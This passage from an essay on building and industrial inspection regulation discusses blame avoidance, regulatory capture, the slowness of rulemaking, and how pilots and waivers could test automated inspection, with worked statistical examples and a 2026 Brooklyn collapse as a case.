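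Regulators also have more to fear from a missed defect than from a needless inspection. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that officials often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because people react more strongly to losses than to gains. Suppose dropping an inspection would save owners $50 million a year and cause one extra death every five years. If society values preventing a death at $14 million, the expected harm is $2.8 million a year, far less than the saving. A regulator might still keep the inspection, because a death has a victim and leads to an investigation, while the savings are spread over thousands of owners.

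A recent disaster in Brooklyn shows that a regulator can be blamed too. On 11 November 2026, a three-storey apartment building collapsed beside a construction site where workers were digging a deep pit, and eight people died. Investigators have not yet established the cause. Lawsuits blame the site's owner, its contractors, an engineering firm and the landlord, and several injured workers have taken steps towards suing the city's Buildings Department (Peltz and Sisak, 2026, *Lawsuits allege corner cutting and ignored warnings*).

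The department responded that the excavation plans had met city requirements. It also noted that private inspectors hired by developers must check some stages of construction. A rule like this gives an agency a defence, because the agency can show that it required someone else to make the check. An agency that had waived the check would have to defend the waiver. This is an inference about incentives and does not show that the department wrote its rules for that purpose.

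A regulator that wants to change a rule may still take years to do it. The legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that court challenges and demands for analysis had "ossified" American rulemaking, making agencies reluctant to revise old rules. New York expects to introduce its façade rule changes in the inspection cycle that begins in 2030. Software can go through many versions in that time, so a rule that named a particular technology could be out of date before it took effect.

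A rule requiring a qualified person is also easy to enforce. An agency can check a licence and a signed report in minutes, but judging a neural network takes test data and specialists. This gives a department with one inspector for every 2,000 buildings a practical reason to keep the older rule, even though a valid signature is weak evidence of a good search.

Many parties who advise regulators have money at stake in inspection fees, jobs, labour savings or drone sales. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation that serves their own interests. His argument could apply equally to inspectors who defend a requirement to hire them and to owners who seek an exemption.

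Cost savings also give regulators a legitimate reason for caution. Crootof and colleagues argue that when the law sets no rule, efficiency tends to push people out of a process. EPRI's survey offers some support for this, since many wind turbine owners in it had no regular schedule for internal blade inspections. If a regulator removes a human inspection, owners may keep the savings rather than spend them on better detection.

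### How pilots and waivers can supply the evidence

A strict rule can prevent anyone from collecting the evidence needed to change it. If every owner must inspect by hand, nobody learns what happens when owners inspect less. Regulators can use pilots and waivers to collect this evidence, but the two help answer different questions.

A side-by-side pilot shows what each method detects. Zanon Diaz and colleagues propose running inspection software in a factory for two or three months with its results hidden, while people continue to inspect as usual. The software cannot influence any decision, so the pilot adds little risk and avoids automation bias. Someone must examine every item on which the software and the inspectors disagree, or the comparison would have the same flaw as the façade pilot proposed in New York.

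A short pilot may contain too few defects to establish a high detection rate. Suppose a factory makes 5,000 devices a month and one in 1,000 has a serious defect. A three-month pilot would include about 15 defects. Even if the software found all of them, the result would show only that its detection rate is at least 82 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Planted defects could supply more cases.

A waiver can show what happens when people inspect less, as the 2025 track waiver is meant to do, but accidents are usually too rare to measure the effect. Suppose New York exempted 500 buildings from hands-on inspection for five years and no masonry fell from any of them. With no accidents in *N* building-years, the highest accident rate consistent with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/*N*. For these 2,500 building-years, that is one accident per 833 building-years. Across the 17,000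 buildings in the city's programme, that rate would mean about 20 accidents a year.

For a waiver to be useful, the regulator therefore has to measure defects as well as accidents. When the waiver ends, inspectors could examine a random sample of the exempt buildings by hand and compare them with similar buildings that had kept the normal schedule. They would record how many serious defects had developed and how long each had probably gone unnoticed.

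Owners who apply for a waiver may have newer structures or better equipment than those who don't, so their good results might not apply to other owners. A regulator could accept more applicants than it needs and choose at random which of them may inspect less. It could also collect some of the data itself, since an applicant who stands to save money has a reason to report few problems.

Before the waiver starts, the regulator should decide which results would extend it and which would end it. Once owners have cut their inspection staff, restoring the old schedule becomes expensive, so they will have a strong reason to argue that disappointing results are inconclusive.
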